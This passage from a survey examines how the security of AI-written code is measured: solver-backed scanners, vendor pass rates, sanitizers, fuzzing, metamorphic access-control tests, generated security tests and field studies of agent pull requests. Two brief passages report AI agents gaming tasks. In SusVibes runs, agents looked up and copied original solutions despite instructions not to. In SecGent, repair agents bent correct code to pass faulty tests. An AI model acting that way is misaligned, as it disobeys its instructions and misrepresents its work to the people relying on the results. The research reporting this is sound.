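In *Broken by Default* (2026), Dominik Blain and Maxime Noiseux, the founders of the security company Cobalt AI, measured how often five models recognise flaws in their own code. They gave the models 89 of their own programs that the company's tool had classed as provably vulnerable. The models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o caught 12 of 18.

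These figures measure only misses, because the experiment included no secure programs. A model that answered "vulnerable" every time would have scored 100%. False alarms are a practical problem with AI reviewers. Justin Cappos, a professor, helped develop the format of a US government contest for AI security tools. According to NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, he thinks the tools did better than expected on complex vulnerabilities but that many of their bug reports are "a lot of junk".

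A judge that looks for a particular defence can also misjudge whether a program is secure. *SoK* used a model to check whether programs applied a recommended defence, and compared its verdicts with exploit tests. Some programs resisted the attack without that defence, so such a judge would raise a false alarm. Others appeared to follow the recommendation but remained open to attack. The repaired `log_message` is like the second group, because it removes `\n` but leaves `\r`, and would seem correct to a reader checking that it removes line breaks.

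### What a solver proves

A solver is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. If the formula describes a program doing something forbidden, a proof that no such values exist covers every input. But the result applies to the formula, so it is only as reliable as the formula's description of the program.

Blain and Noiseux used Z3, a widely used solver, on 3,500 programs that seven models wrote in response to 500 prompts. Their company's tool, COBALT, first searches the code for suspicious patterns. In C, one of these is a request for enough memory to hold *n* whole numbers:

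```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes up 4 bytes. COBALT uses Z3 to check whether 4*n* can be smaller than *n* for some 32-bit value of *n*. No positive number satisfies this in ordinary arithmetic, but 32-bit arithmetic wraps around to 0 after 2³² − 1, so Z3 can return *n* = 2³⁰ + 1. Then 4*n* = 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4, so the program reserves 4 bytes and then stores more than a billion numbers.

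The arithmetic is correct, but it does not establish what the paper calls "ground-truth exploitability". The formula lets *n* take any value, but the rest of the program might never allow it to exceed 100. On most 64-bit computers, C also does this particular multiplication with 64 bits. The result, 2³² + 4, fits, so the program requests the right amount of memory and nothing overflows. The proof is more relevant to small devices with 32-bit processors.

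Calling the result a "proof" also overstates the solver's role. As the paper describes it, the formula depends only on the size of the elements, so the solver, Z3, will give the same answer for every program that matches the pattern. The pattern search decides which programs count as vulnerable, and the solver adds an example value. Programs that match no pattern get the label "clean", but this does not prove that they are secure.

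The headline rate of 55.8% includes both findings with a solver result and findings based only on a pattern. About 1,950 programs had at least one finding, but only 1,055 findings came with a solver result, so roughly 900 programs count as vulnerable because of a pattern alone.

Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven findings and succeeded with six. The abstract describes all six as crashes under AddressSanitizer, the memory-error detector, but only four were memory faults. In the other two, they recovered a password from its scrambled form and injected a database command. Since they chose the seven findings and wrote the code that supplied the dangerous values, six out of seven is not an estimate of the share of other findings that are exploitable.

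### Six tools against one

*Broken by Default* is best known for its claim that six standard tools together flag only 7.6% of AI-written programs and miss 97.8% of the proven flaws. The comparison used 250 programs from an earlier version of the study, and the six tools did not all examine the same ones:

| Tool | Programs examined | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| COBALT | 250 | 162 (64.8%), 90 of them with a solver result |
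| Semgrep and Bandit together | 250 | 19 (7.6%) |
| Cppcheck | 87 in C | 0 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 87 in C | 0 |
| FlawFinder | 87 in C | 4 (4.6%) |
| CodeQL | the 90 with a solver result | 0 |

The 7.6% therefore counts only programs flagged by Semgrep or Bandit. FlawFinder flagged weak random numbers in two C programs that neither had flagged, which brings the total to between 21 and 23 programs, or 8.4% to 9.2%. The figure for all six tools could be higher still, because Blain and Noiseux did not run CodeQL on the other 160 programs.

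The 97.8% is 88 of the 90 programs with a solver result. Semgrep flagged the other two for using `strcat`, without detecting the overflow. But COBALT's own patterns selected all 90 programs, so COBALT finds 100% of them by definition. A fair comparison would start with flaws collected without COBALT's patterns.

The paper's figures also show that COBALT flagged only 11 of the 19 programs that Semgrep and Bandit flagged. For each of the other eight, either COBALT missed a flaw or the scanners raised a false alarm, and the paper does not establish which.

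The evidence still supports the narrower finding that these scanners do not warn about unguarded multiplication in a memory request, which matters on systems where that multiplication can overflow. This gap can't explain all of CodeQL's misses, because 22 of the 90 programs were in Python, whose integers do not wrap around and whose programs do not normally call `malloc`.

### How errors change a measured rate

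Let *v* be the true share of vulnerable programs, *m* the share of vulnerable programs that the oracle misses, and *f* the share of secure programs that it wrongly flags. The measured vulnerability rate is:

*r* = *v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*f*

With a good exploit test, *f* is close to 0, because the test reports a flaw only after the attack has worked. Then *r* = *v*(1 − *m*), which can't be larger than *v*, so a rate based on exploits is a lower bound on *v*. If the attacks succeed on 40% of programs, at least 40% are vulnerable to the weaknesses under test, and better attacks could only raise the figure.

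This reasoning assumes that a test fails a program only when an attack succeeds. If a test also fails programs that crash or return the wrong value, as on CWEval, *f* is no longer 0, although counting only working programs removes most of the problem. The bound also applies only to the tasks in the benchmark, and it does not hold for comparisons between models. If attacks succeed on 30% of one model's programs and 40% of another's, the first model could be less secure, because the attacks may miss more of its flaws.

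For a static analyser, both *m* and *f* can be large, and they push the rate in opposite directions. Suppose a scanner misses half of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flags a tenth of the secure ones:

| True vulnerable share | Correct warnings | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 6% | 26% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 12% |

The same scanner reports too few vulnerable programs in the first collection and more than twice the true number in the second. False alarms always raise the vulnerability rate a static scanner reports, but that rate is too high only if false alarms outnumber misses. For this scanner, that happens when fewer than about 17% of programs are vulnerable. This threshold is *v* = *f*/(*f* + *m*), where *v* is the share of programs that are vulnerable, *f* is the share of safe programs the scanner flags, and *m* is the share of vulnerable programs it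 misses.

A researcher who knows both error rates can calculate the true share, *v* = (*r* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*). For the first collection, this gives (0.26 − 0.10)/0.40, or 40%. But *m* is hard to measure, because it requires knowing about the flaws the scanner missed.

For web applications, *SoK* reports the share of all programs that both work and are secure, and the share of working programs that are secure. It does not report the share of all programs that are secure, because exploits also fail on programs that never start.

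### Veracode's pass rate

The most widely reported figures on AI-written code come from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. It gives models 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that doesn't mention security, and Veracode's own static analyser scans the result. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gives an average pass rate of about 55%, and its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), from July, gives 56%.

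Neither publication reports a functional test. The July report contrasts "functional output" with secure output, but its figure of nearly 100% is for correct syntax. A function that compiled and did nothing could count as a success on both measures. The 44% failure rate is therefore not a conditional vulnerability rate and should not be compared with the results from CWEval or SusVibes. It isn't a lower bound either, since a scanner can raise false alarms.

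Pass rates varied widely around the average, depending on the weakness. In July the pass rate was 87% for cryptography and 83% for SQL injection, in which an attacker adds commands to a database query. It was 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. False alarms probably do not explain most of the log injection failures, because nearly all working programs for CWEval's log injection tasks also proved vulnerable in its exploit tests.

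On 29 October 2026 Veracode (2026) announced an average score of 62%, which it called the first meaningful gain since the series began in 2025. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, found that the scores of the 18 models do average 62.1%, but the rates for the four weaknesses average 50.4% and those for the four languages 52.9%. If every weakness still has the same number of tasks, these averages should agree. Cross-site scripting improved by three points and the other three weaknesses by less than one. These gains can't produce a six-point rise. Vonk points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the increase may come from the choice of models.

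The July figures have a similar problem. Models specialised for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, so the headline figure of 56% can't be an average over both groups. The group figures may cover a different set of models from the headline figure.

The best score in the October announcement, 73%, is one point above the previous high, the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025. That difference is less than one task out of 80. The announcement instead gives the previous high as 68%.

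### Verdicts that depend on an unstated threat model

Two oracles can disagree without either being wrong if they assume different attackers. One of SecCodeBench-V2's judged tasks asks a model to "optimize" a web service's settings file, which contains a database user name and password in plain text. The request asks the model to include the database connection information and never mentions secrecy, but the judges must call the answer unsafe if either the user name or the password appears in plain text.

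That rule makes sense for the password when the source code will be published. Leaving the password in place does little harm if the file never leaves one developer's computer and the database accepts connections only from that computer. Counting the user name is harder to defend, because `root` is a common default that an attacker would try first anyway.

The functional rule adds to the difficulty because it requires that the user name and password "can be obtained from the configuration file". A model could replace both with references to values stored elsewhere on the server. One judge might accept this as the standard solution, while another might decide that the file no longer contains the credentials.

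The other oracles depend on similar assumptions. The memory request that COBALT classes as provably vulnerable is a flaw on a 32-bit device but usually harmless on a 64-bit server. The one exploit that failed in Blain and Noiseux's trial targeted a program that unpacked an archive without checking where its files would go. Python 3.12 blocked the attack, so whether the program is vulnerable depends on its users' version of Python. Vonk describes a line on a personal website that inserts search results as HTML and relies on a search library to make the text safe first. A pattern rule would flag the line, wrongly so long as the library makes the text safe.

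A benchmark could prevent such disputes by stating the threat model in each prompt, but that would also remind the model being tested to think about security, which CWEval's designers tried to avoid. Benchmark designers could instead publish the threat model beside the security test, where readers can check it and the model being tested does not see it.

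## Trials of security checks added to functional testing

A tester who has decided what a program must not do can often test for it with the existing functional suite. The suite's inputs reach much of the program, so the tester can keep them and change only what the tests check.

### Sanitizers under existing tests

Tools called sanitizers already provide suitable checks for C and C++ programs. A sanitizer builds extra checks into a program and stops it when one fails. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes three common ones. AddressSanitizer detects reads and writes outside a block of memory or in memory the program has already freed. MemorySanitizer detects reads of memory the program hasn't filled yet. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects operations whose behavior the language doesn't define, such as certain integer overflows.

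Take a C program that reserves memory for a 20-character name and doesn't check the length:

```c
char *name = malloc(20);
strcpy(name, input);
printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
```

A functional test with a 24-letter surname may still pass if the name prints correctly. AddressSanitizer surrounds each block with a forbidden zone and checks memory accesses against it, so the same test now stops at `strcpy`. The tester hasn't changed the input or the expected output, but the test fails because the error no longer has to affect the printed text to be detected. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) describes similar tools for programs that run on graphics processors. These tools also detect when parts of a program interfere with each other's data.

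The sanitizer can report an error only if a test triggers it. If every surname in the suite is short, the program never writes past the end of the block, and the suite passes with or without the sanitizer. AddressSanitizer normally checks the bounds of whole blocks, not of the fields inside them. If a program stores a name and an "is administrator" flag side by side in one block, a slightly overlong name can overwrite the flag without leaving the block.

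### Fuzzing from functional tests

Fuzzers can supply the missing inputs by modifying inputs that already work, called seeds, and a functional suite is a good source of them. Suppose a program reads images and rejects any file that doesn't begin with the right four bytes. A random file has about one chance in four billion of passing that check. An image from the functional suite passes, and the fuzzer can then change its stated width or cut the file short. *Orion* (2025) notes that fuzzers try common boundary values on their own, but that complicated input checks often require specially prepared seeds.

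*deepSURF* (2025) uses fuzzing with a memory check to test libraries in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors but lets programmers switch off some of its protections. The tool generates small programs that call a library in different ways, then fuzzes them. It found 26 memory bugs, 6 of them previously unknown, and missed 11 that other people had reported. RUG, the best existing tool in the comparison, found no memory corruption with its usual fuzzer, so the way a test calls the library matters a great deal. Because *deepSURF* generated its own calling programs, its results don't measure how many bugs a project's existing tests would reveal. A suite that calls the library in only a few ways would probably reveal fewer.

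Wienczkowski (2026) notes in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* that fuzzing is also hard to fit into the short checks that development teams run on every change. Teams can run it separately instead, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service now does this for more than 1,000 open-source projects.

More computing time doesn't help a fuzzer detect flaws that break no memory rule. An online shop can show one customer another customer's invoice, or a program can pass an attacker's command to a database, without any memory error. As with log forging, the fuzzer might send the right attack but fail to report the flaw because nothing crashed.

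### Metamorphic tests of access control

To test access control directly, a tester needs to know which users may see which pages, but large web applications often have no complete list of these permissions. *Metamorphic Security Testing for Web Systems* (Mai, Pastore and colleagues, 2019) avoids the need for one by comparing the responses that two users receive.

Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security*, extend the method. They describe a small site with two users, a tester and a developer. The tester's pages link to some statistics, a profile and a command that starts a worker machine. The developer's pages link only to the statistics and the profile. A test of the missing link would go as follows:

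1. Log in as the tester, follow the link that starts the machine and save the response.
2. Repeat the same actions with the developer's name and password.
3. Report a vulnerability if the two responses are the same.

In general, for two users *A* and *B* and an address *u*:

if *B* cannot reach *u* through the site's own pages, *B* is not *A*'s supervisor, and *A*'s response is not an error, then response(*A*, *u*) ≠ response(*B*, *u*).

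Neither response has to look wrong by itself, as with the login test that compared a registered name with an unregistered one. The tool collects inputs from a crawler, which follows a site's links and buttons, and from scripts that engineers wrote for their functional tests. The scripts perform long sequences of actions that the crawler doesn't trigger.

The relation relies on the site's links to show who may see what, and the links are sometimes wrong. If the site mistakenly shows the developer the link, the relation doesn't apply and the test misses the flaw. If anyone may open a help page but the developer's menu leaves it out, the relation raises a false alarm. An exact comparison would also miss a page that shows both users the same secrets but greets each of them by name.

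Even so, the method works well on the flaws it targets. With 22 relations, Mai and colleagues found 10 of 12 vulnerabilities in a commercial system and Jenkins, a widely used program for building and testing software. With 76 relations, Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues found 85% of the targeted vulnerabilities in Jenkins and Joomla, a system for managing websites. They also found a previously unreported vulnerability in Jenkins. At most 0.19% of the modified inputs raised a false alarm, which could still mean up to 19 for every 10,000 inputs.

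These relations can be reused on new applications because each one describes a rule rather than a specific attack on one program. For example, a site must show the login page again after a session expires. A test can check this by logging in, moving the system clock forward and reusing the old session. This test would have caught the AI-written session code in SusVibes that recorded an expiry time but never checked it.

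Each rule still covers only its own kind of flaw. Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues judged that their relations could detect 101 of 223 types of weakness that arise from mistakes in security design. The relations covered 34 types of authorisation weakness, compared with 13 for four other tools combined, but 8 types of encryption weakness, compared with 18 for the other tools. A password written into the source code, for instance, does not change the responses users receive, so a tool has to read the code to find it.

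### How AuraForge accepts a security test

Flaws that no general rule covers need their own tests, and those tests can be wrong. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes security tests for features that human developers first implemented insecurely. Like SusVibes, it starts from the developers' later repair. The system runs the new tests on the vulnerable and repaired versions, each in a fresh environment. It accepts the tests only if both runs finish without errors and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one.

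For `log_message`, the one-line check with the message "hello" would not qualify, because both versions pass it, but the same check with the forged entry would. The forged-entry check would also qualify if the repair removed `\n` but not `\r`, because the forged entry contains no `\r`. Wang and colleagues call their acceptance rule "necessary rather than sufficient" because it uses a single pair of programs.

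A test can also fit the developers' repair too closely and reject other good solutions. The Python library markdownify converts web pages into Markdown, a plain-text format that marks a third-level heading with three `#` characters. The library took the number of `#` characters from the heading's tag, so the short tag `<h9999999>` made it produce about ten million, and a larger number could exhaust the computer's memory. The developers limited headings to level six and wrote a test requiring `<h10>` to give the same result as `<h6>`. Four AI-written solutions instead printed the text of such a heading without any `#` characters. These solutions were just as safe, but all four failed the developers' test. They passed AuraForge's test, which requires the output to stay short.

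To encourage tests of this kind, AuraForge divides the work between two AI agents. One reads public reports of the vulnerability but can't see the project's code. It lists what must never happen, several ways to attack, and details that may differ between correct programs. The other agent writes the tests and checks for the effect of each attack, not for a particular defence.

Wang and colleagues compared the results with the developers' own security tests on 2,450 AI-written solutions, all of which passed their projects' functional tests:

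| | Developers' tests | AuraForge's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions rejected | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Secure solutions rejected | 16.7% | 2.8% |

The second row is better evidence than the first. The two suites agreed on 93% of the solutions, and Wang and colleagues treated those shared verdicts as correct. They ran new attacks only when the suites disagreed. Flaws that both suites missed were therefore not counted, so the true detection rates could be lower than 98%.

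Among the known misses, the developers' suites accepted 30 vulnerable solutions, 23 of them because a test tried only one input or one route through the code. For example, one test tried to link an account while logged out. A solution refused that request but let any logged-in user do the same thing to someone else's account. AuraForge's suites accepted 25 vulnerable solutions, 11 of them because a test tried only a single input. In the other 14 cases, the check could not have detected the flaw. This can happen when a test replaces part of the program with a simplified stand-in. If the stand-in never follows redirects, the test can't reveal a bug in how the program follows them.

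### Attack tests as part of the specification

Developers can also show security tests to a model before it writes any code. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tried this with five models on 31 small Python tasks from three benchmarks, including CWEval. Each task had visible tests, which the model could see, and hidden tests used only for scoring. The hidden tests targeted the same weakness as the visible ones with different kinds of attack, for example by using a different encoding or a more deeply nested path.

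For 22 of the tasks, Liang and colleagues had to build the tests themselves, and they checked those tests more thoroughly than AuraForge does. A secure program had to pass every test, and a working but vulnerable program had to fail at least one security test. Each program had to give the same results in three fresh runs. The hidden tests could not reuse inputs from the visible ones. Two AI models then reviewed each task without knowing which program was supposed to be secure, and a third settled disagreements. Three doctoral students then reviewed everything by hand.

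Showing the models the visible tests raised the share of programs that passed all the hidden tests, both functional and security, by 19.3 percentage points on average. For Qwen3-32B on CWEval, the share rose from 22% to 73%. Functional tests alone also improved the results of all three models that Liang and colleagues ran on CWEval, but by less than the full set did.

Showing the model the tests made the results worse in two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. On one benchmark, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, produced more working programs, but the share that passed the hidden security tests fell from 74.5% to 56.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that test code can draw a model's attention to particular values and away from the written description.

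The study also returned error messages to the models after they had written their programs. The models wrote 465 programs from the description alone, and 252 of these failed a visible test. The models could revise a failing program up to twice. When they received every error message, 83 programs went from failing the hidden tests to passing them, and 3 went from passing to failing. When they received shorter messages that put security failures first, 80 programs went from failing to passing and none went the other way. Each kind of message did better than the other on six programs, and the results were the same for the other 453.

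| What the model received | Programs that passed the visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| Description and visible tests | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |
| Description, then all error messages | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |
| Description, then short error messages | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |

The third row includes the same 213 programs as the first, because a program that passed the visible tests on the first attempt needed no revision. Subtracting them leaves 147 programs that passed only after the model saw error messages. Of those, 37 (25%) failed a hidden test, compared with 5.6% of the programs that passed on the first attempt. The revised programs probably came from harder tasks, which would explain part of the difference. But adjusting code until it passes known tests also makes passing them weaker evidence that the code is correct, as the program-repair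 experiments showed.

One of the programs that passed only the visible tests was supposed to check web addresses. It failed a hidden test that put a user name in front of the site's name. In `https://example.com@attacker.com`, "example.com" is the user name, and a browser would go to attacker.com. A program that looks for "example.com" at the start of the address accepts it.

More rounds of revision can't fix a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, because the model has no failing test to learn from. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the visible tests for one benchmark in advance, all 55 of its programs passed them, so the model received no error messages. About 18% of the programs failed the hidden tests.

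None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The repairs did happen, since each was identified by comparing two versions of the same program. But the study's 2,705 runs are repeated attempts at only 31 tasks, so the repair rate could be quite different on other tasks.

### Tests that a model writes for itself

Users who ask for a new program seldom have security tests to give the model, so Al Mamun and Uddin have the model write them. Their system, SecGent, searches MITRE's catalogue for the five weaknesses most relevant to the task. One AI agent uses these weaknesses to write a functional test and a security test before any code exists. Another agent writes the program without seeing the tests and can attempt up to two repairs if the program fails. SecGent keeps a repair only if the repaired program passes a test that the previous version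 failed and still passes every test that the previous version passed.

Al Mamun and Uddin scored the programs with CWEval's own tests, which SecGent never used. When four models with downloadable weights received only the task description, 29.2% of their working programs failed CWEval's security test. The table gives the averages for these models under five methods, with the last column calculated from the other two:

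| Method | Work | Work and pass the security test | Vulnerable share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 73.0% | 51.7% | 29.2% |
| Relevant weaknesses added to the prompt | 69.5% | 61.9% | 10.9% |
| Explanations and examples of past flaws added (CodeGuarder) | 60.1% | 51.9% | 13.7% |
| Review by a second AI agent (AutoGen) | 79.1% | 59.1% | 25.3% |
| SecGent | 79.6% | 71.6% | 10.1% |

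CodeGuarder more than halved the vulnerable share of working programs, but so many of its programs stopped working that its users would have gained almost nothing. Listing weaknesses in the prompt also broke the web-header program, which accepted only one language code even though browsers often send a list such as `en-US, en;q=0.9`. SecGent's version rejected only line breaks, and four of its five attempts passed both the functional and security tests.

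SecGent's main advantage over listing weaknesses in the prompt is that more of its programs work. Across these four models and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 71 repairs turned a program that failed at least one of CWEval's two tests into one that passed both, and in 66 of them the original program hadn't worked. Only 10 repairs made a program secure without also fixing its function. Checking the program against its own tests therefore mostly restored lost function, while the security test helped prevent repairs from removing a defence.

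Faulty tests also made some programs worse. Eleven repairs made a good program fail one of CWEval's tests. In one task, the program had to return the contents of a folder, but the generated test wrongly required the list to include the folder's own name. The original program was correct, and the agent added a false entry with that name to make the test pass. Four other harmful repairs came from a Python log injection task, where the agent changed secure code to pass an incorrect security test.

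SecGent offers some evidence that guidance about one weakness can help with another. On 13 of the 119 tasks, its search missed the weakness that CWEval lists. Its programs still passed the security tests 64.6% of the time on those tasks, compared with 47.7% for programs written from the task description alone. For four of the 13 tasks, however, the search had found a closely related weakness, so not all of them test whether guidance helps against unrelated attacks.

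Simply asking for secure code can also reduce the number of programs that work. Al Mamun and Uddin ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 of the tasks. When they asked it to check that its programs worked, 94.2% worked and 86.7% were both working and secure. When they also asked for secure code, 88.8% worked and 87.9% were both working and secure. The share of working programs that were vulnerable fell from 8% to 1%, but the share of all programs that were both working and secure rose by only 1.2 percentage points.

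### General requirements compared with named weaknesses

A security requirement such as "limit the length of every input" applies to many programs and can be followed without knowing which attack a tester will try. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) tested whether such requirements help a model. Farinha also wrote the security manual that the requirements came from, and a program selected those that seemed relevant to each task.

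In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each of BaxBench's 28 web applications once under each of three conditions. In the third, the model received BaxBench's own reminder, which names the weaknesses that the benchmark's exploits test for.

| Prompt | Work | Work and resist the exploits | Secure share of working applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| General requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
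| Reminder that names the tested weaknesses | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The general requirements did as well as the reminder on the share in the last column, although the model had no information about which exploits would be used. But they produced only one more working, secure application than the task description alone. The share rose mainly because fewer working applications were vulnerable, three compared with nine without the requirements.

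Some of the lost function is open to dispute. Six applications that worked without the requirements failed with them. Two contained ordinary programming errors, but the other four were stricter than the functional tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1". Another would not start with the benchmark's 11-character secret key. The task description did not state that such short values would work, so a developer might well prefer the stricter version.

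Farinha also ran 59 Python tasks from DualGauge, which uses a language model to judge test results. The number of programs that passed all the security tests rose from 26 to 46, but the number that passed all the functional tests fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both rose from 12 to 18, but chance could explain this increase (p = 0.109). Both trials had only one attempt per task, so neither is enough to determine whether the requirements lead to more usable programs. The judge also wrongly marked every security test as passed in two tasks where the code had not run.

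In one clear case from the BaxBench trial, none of the 41 requirements for a task covered an attack in which the attacker supplies a very slow regular expression. The application written with those requirements failed the exploit test, as did the one written from the task description alone. The application written with the reminder, which named the weakness, passed.

The requirements also led the model to add protections that BaxBench doesn't test. Sixteen of the 28 applications limited request rates or resource use, and five locked an account after repeated failed logins. No application in the other two groups had either protection. Farinha found these protections by searching the text of the code, which doesn't show whether they work.

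Naming the weakness helped more here than in SusVibes, probably because the projects in SusVibes are much larger.

### Training on security tests

Developers can use security tests to repair individual programs or to train models. Wang and colleagues collected AI-written solutions that passed both functional and security tests, then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to produce similar ones.

Wang and colleagues first had to stop the agents that wrote those solutions from copying the developers' repairs. In 5,174 earlier runs on SusVibes, the agents could read each project's history and use the internet, but had instructions not to look up the original solution. They found and used it in 16% of the runs. The researchers therefore deleted the project histories, removed other copies of the original code and blocked downloads.

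Training more than doubled the number of SusVibes tasks that the model solved:

| Training on solutions chosen with | Working solutions (of 186) | Working and secure | Vulnerable share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24 | 4 | 83% |
| Developers' security tests | 41 | 9 | 78% |
| AuraForge's security tests | 52 | 11 | 79% |

Nearly all of the gain came from an increase in working solutions. The share of working solutions that were vulnerable hardly changed, and AuraForge's better tests gave no advantage on that measure.

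On 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks from projects that were not in the training data, the model produced 10 working solutions before training with AuraForge's tests, and none of them passed the security tests. After training, it produced 30 working solutions, of which 7 passed. This suggests that the model learned something about security that it could apply to unfamiliar projects, although most of its working solutions were still insecure.

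## Observations of AI-written code in use

Benchmark designers choose tasks in which a flaw is likely, so to learn how often AI tools add flaws to ordinary projects, researchers have to examine code that people accepted and know which of it came from AI. Most identify AI-written code by traces the tools leave. Some agents submit work from their own accounts, and others add a line to each commit (a recorded change to a project's files) that names the tool as co-author.

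### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker of published flaws in AI-written code. For each published flaw, the tracker looks for the commit that fixed it, then searches the project's history for the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines. According to its methods page, it checks that earlier commit for signatures of 40 AI tools. If it finds one, a language model judges whether the commit caused the flaw.

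The latest count on the tracker's page lists 78 vulnerabilities for the period from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them of high or critical severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives monthly figures of 6 for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. One project can account for much of such a rise. Five of the ten most recent entries on the tracker's page concern OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant.

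One of the OpenClaw flaws is easy to miss with functional tests. The program accepted chat messages only from senders on an approved list, but it compared the list with display names, which senders can change. A test with one approved and one unapproved sender would probably pass, but an attacker could still have messages accepted by using an approved sender's ID as a display name.

The tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories and could trace a repair in about 24% of them, or roughly 11,200. The 78 cases are 0.7% of these, but that is not the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused. Hanqing Zhao of SSLab told The Register, in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that the lab couldn't detect AI involvement in the other cases. OpenClaw, for example, has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but the lab could confirm AI involvement in only about 20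 because most of the traces are gone. Zhao estimates from projects like this that the true number is 5 to 10 times the count. The estimate is rough because projects known for heavy AI use may have more undetected AI involvement than others.

The age of the code also distorts the ratio, because many flaws that researchers publish today are older than coding agents. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI now writes half of all code. If AI had also written half of the code behind these advisories, a share of 0.7% would make AI-written code look extremely safe.

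Georgia Tech SSLab calls its numbers a "strict lower bound", which is too strong because the language model can also wrongly identify an AI commit as the source of a flaw. The numbers also leave out flaws that agents repair. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for traces of coding agents in security fixes and treats these traces as possible evidence, not proof, that an agent wrote the fix.

### Pull requests by coding agents

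Studies of pull requests can calculate a rate because they also include changes in which nobody found a flaw. Many use AIDev, which *VeeReview* (2026) describes as a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. A curated subset covers 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 of the more popular GitHub projects.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared the curated part with 4,027 pull requests by people. All the pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents are now old. To judge security, Kraishan searched the added Python, JavaScript and TypeScript lines for text patterns associated with eight types of weakness, such as a password written into the code. Kraishan calls a match a "smell" because it may be harmless.

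| Author | Pull requests searched | With at least one smell | Reverted within 90 days of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,225 | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| All five agents | 7,708 | 2.9% | not given |
| Cursor | 571 | 1.6% | 11.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 4,570 | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 241 | 9.5% | 10.5% |

The agents' lower overall rate comes mainly from fewer passwords in the code and fewer calls that run text as a program. Claude Code's high rate is probably largely due to the size of its pull requests. Its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and the differences between agents and people were negligible per added line. Projects merged 271 of Claude Code's 459 pull requests into their code.

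The pattern search would not flag `log_message`, because log injection is not among the eight weaknesses. It would also miss OpenClaw's display-name flaw, which depends on what the name means, not on a suspicious call. So the 2.9% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of vulnerable pull requests.

The comparison with people is also loose, because the human and agent pull requests come from partly different projects. The human ones come from 810 projects, which received 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. The revert figures include 17,756 from Codex alone, so many of those must come from other projects. Restricting the comparison to shared projects would exclude many agent pull requests. *VeeReview* found no suitable human counterpart in the same project for 2,194 of 3,760 agent pull requests.

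Other scanners give higher rates. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined 322 merged changes in which agents reorganised Python code. Bandit raised at least one security warning in 49 of them (15.3%), mostly about risky habits rather than severe flaws. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran CodeQL on public files attributed to tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and 12.1% had a security finding. Differences in the scanners' rules and in what each study counted probably explain as much of the spread from 3% to 15% as differences in the code do.

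*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 agent pull requests concerned with security and found that the most common Semgrep warning was about regular expressions that an attacker can make extremely slow. This closely matches the benchmarks, where Santos de Moura and colleagues found the same weakness returning in several of the newest models.

### Ordinary defects in AI and human code

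Developers usually revert (undo) a change for reasons other than security, but reverts and bug fixes indicate whether accepted AI code works. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits in the same projects. It also found that AI agents had written the commit just before a human bug fix in the same file less often than their share of all commits would predict.

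The second result may reflect which files agents change. If they mostly change documentation and tests, their commits will seldom precede a bug fix, however good or bad their program code is. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) supports this explanation. It used a detector to label code in 1,000 leading GitHub projects and found AI-written code concentrated in tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and the security-critical settings.

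Two other studies found differences in opposite directions. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merged agent pull requests contained bug-causing commits less often than human ones, but the difference was significant in only one of the quarters it examined. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI needed more follow-up changes than human ones. It studied code that was likely to be AI-generated rather than work signed by agents, so the two results may concern different ways of using AI.

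### Whether accepted code had passed its tests

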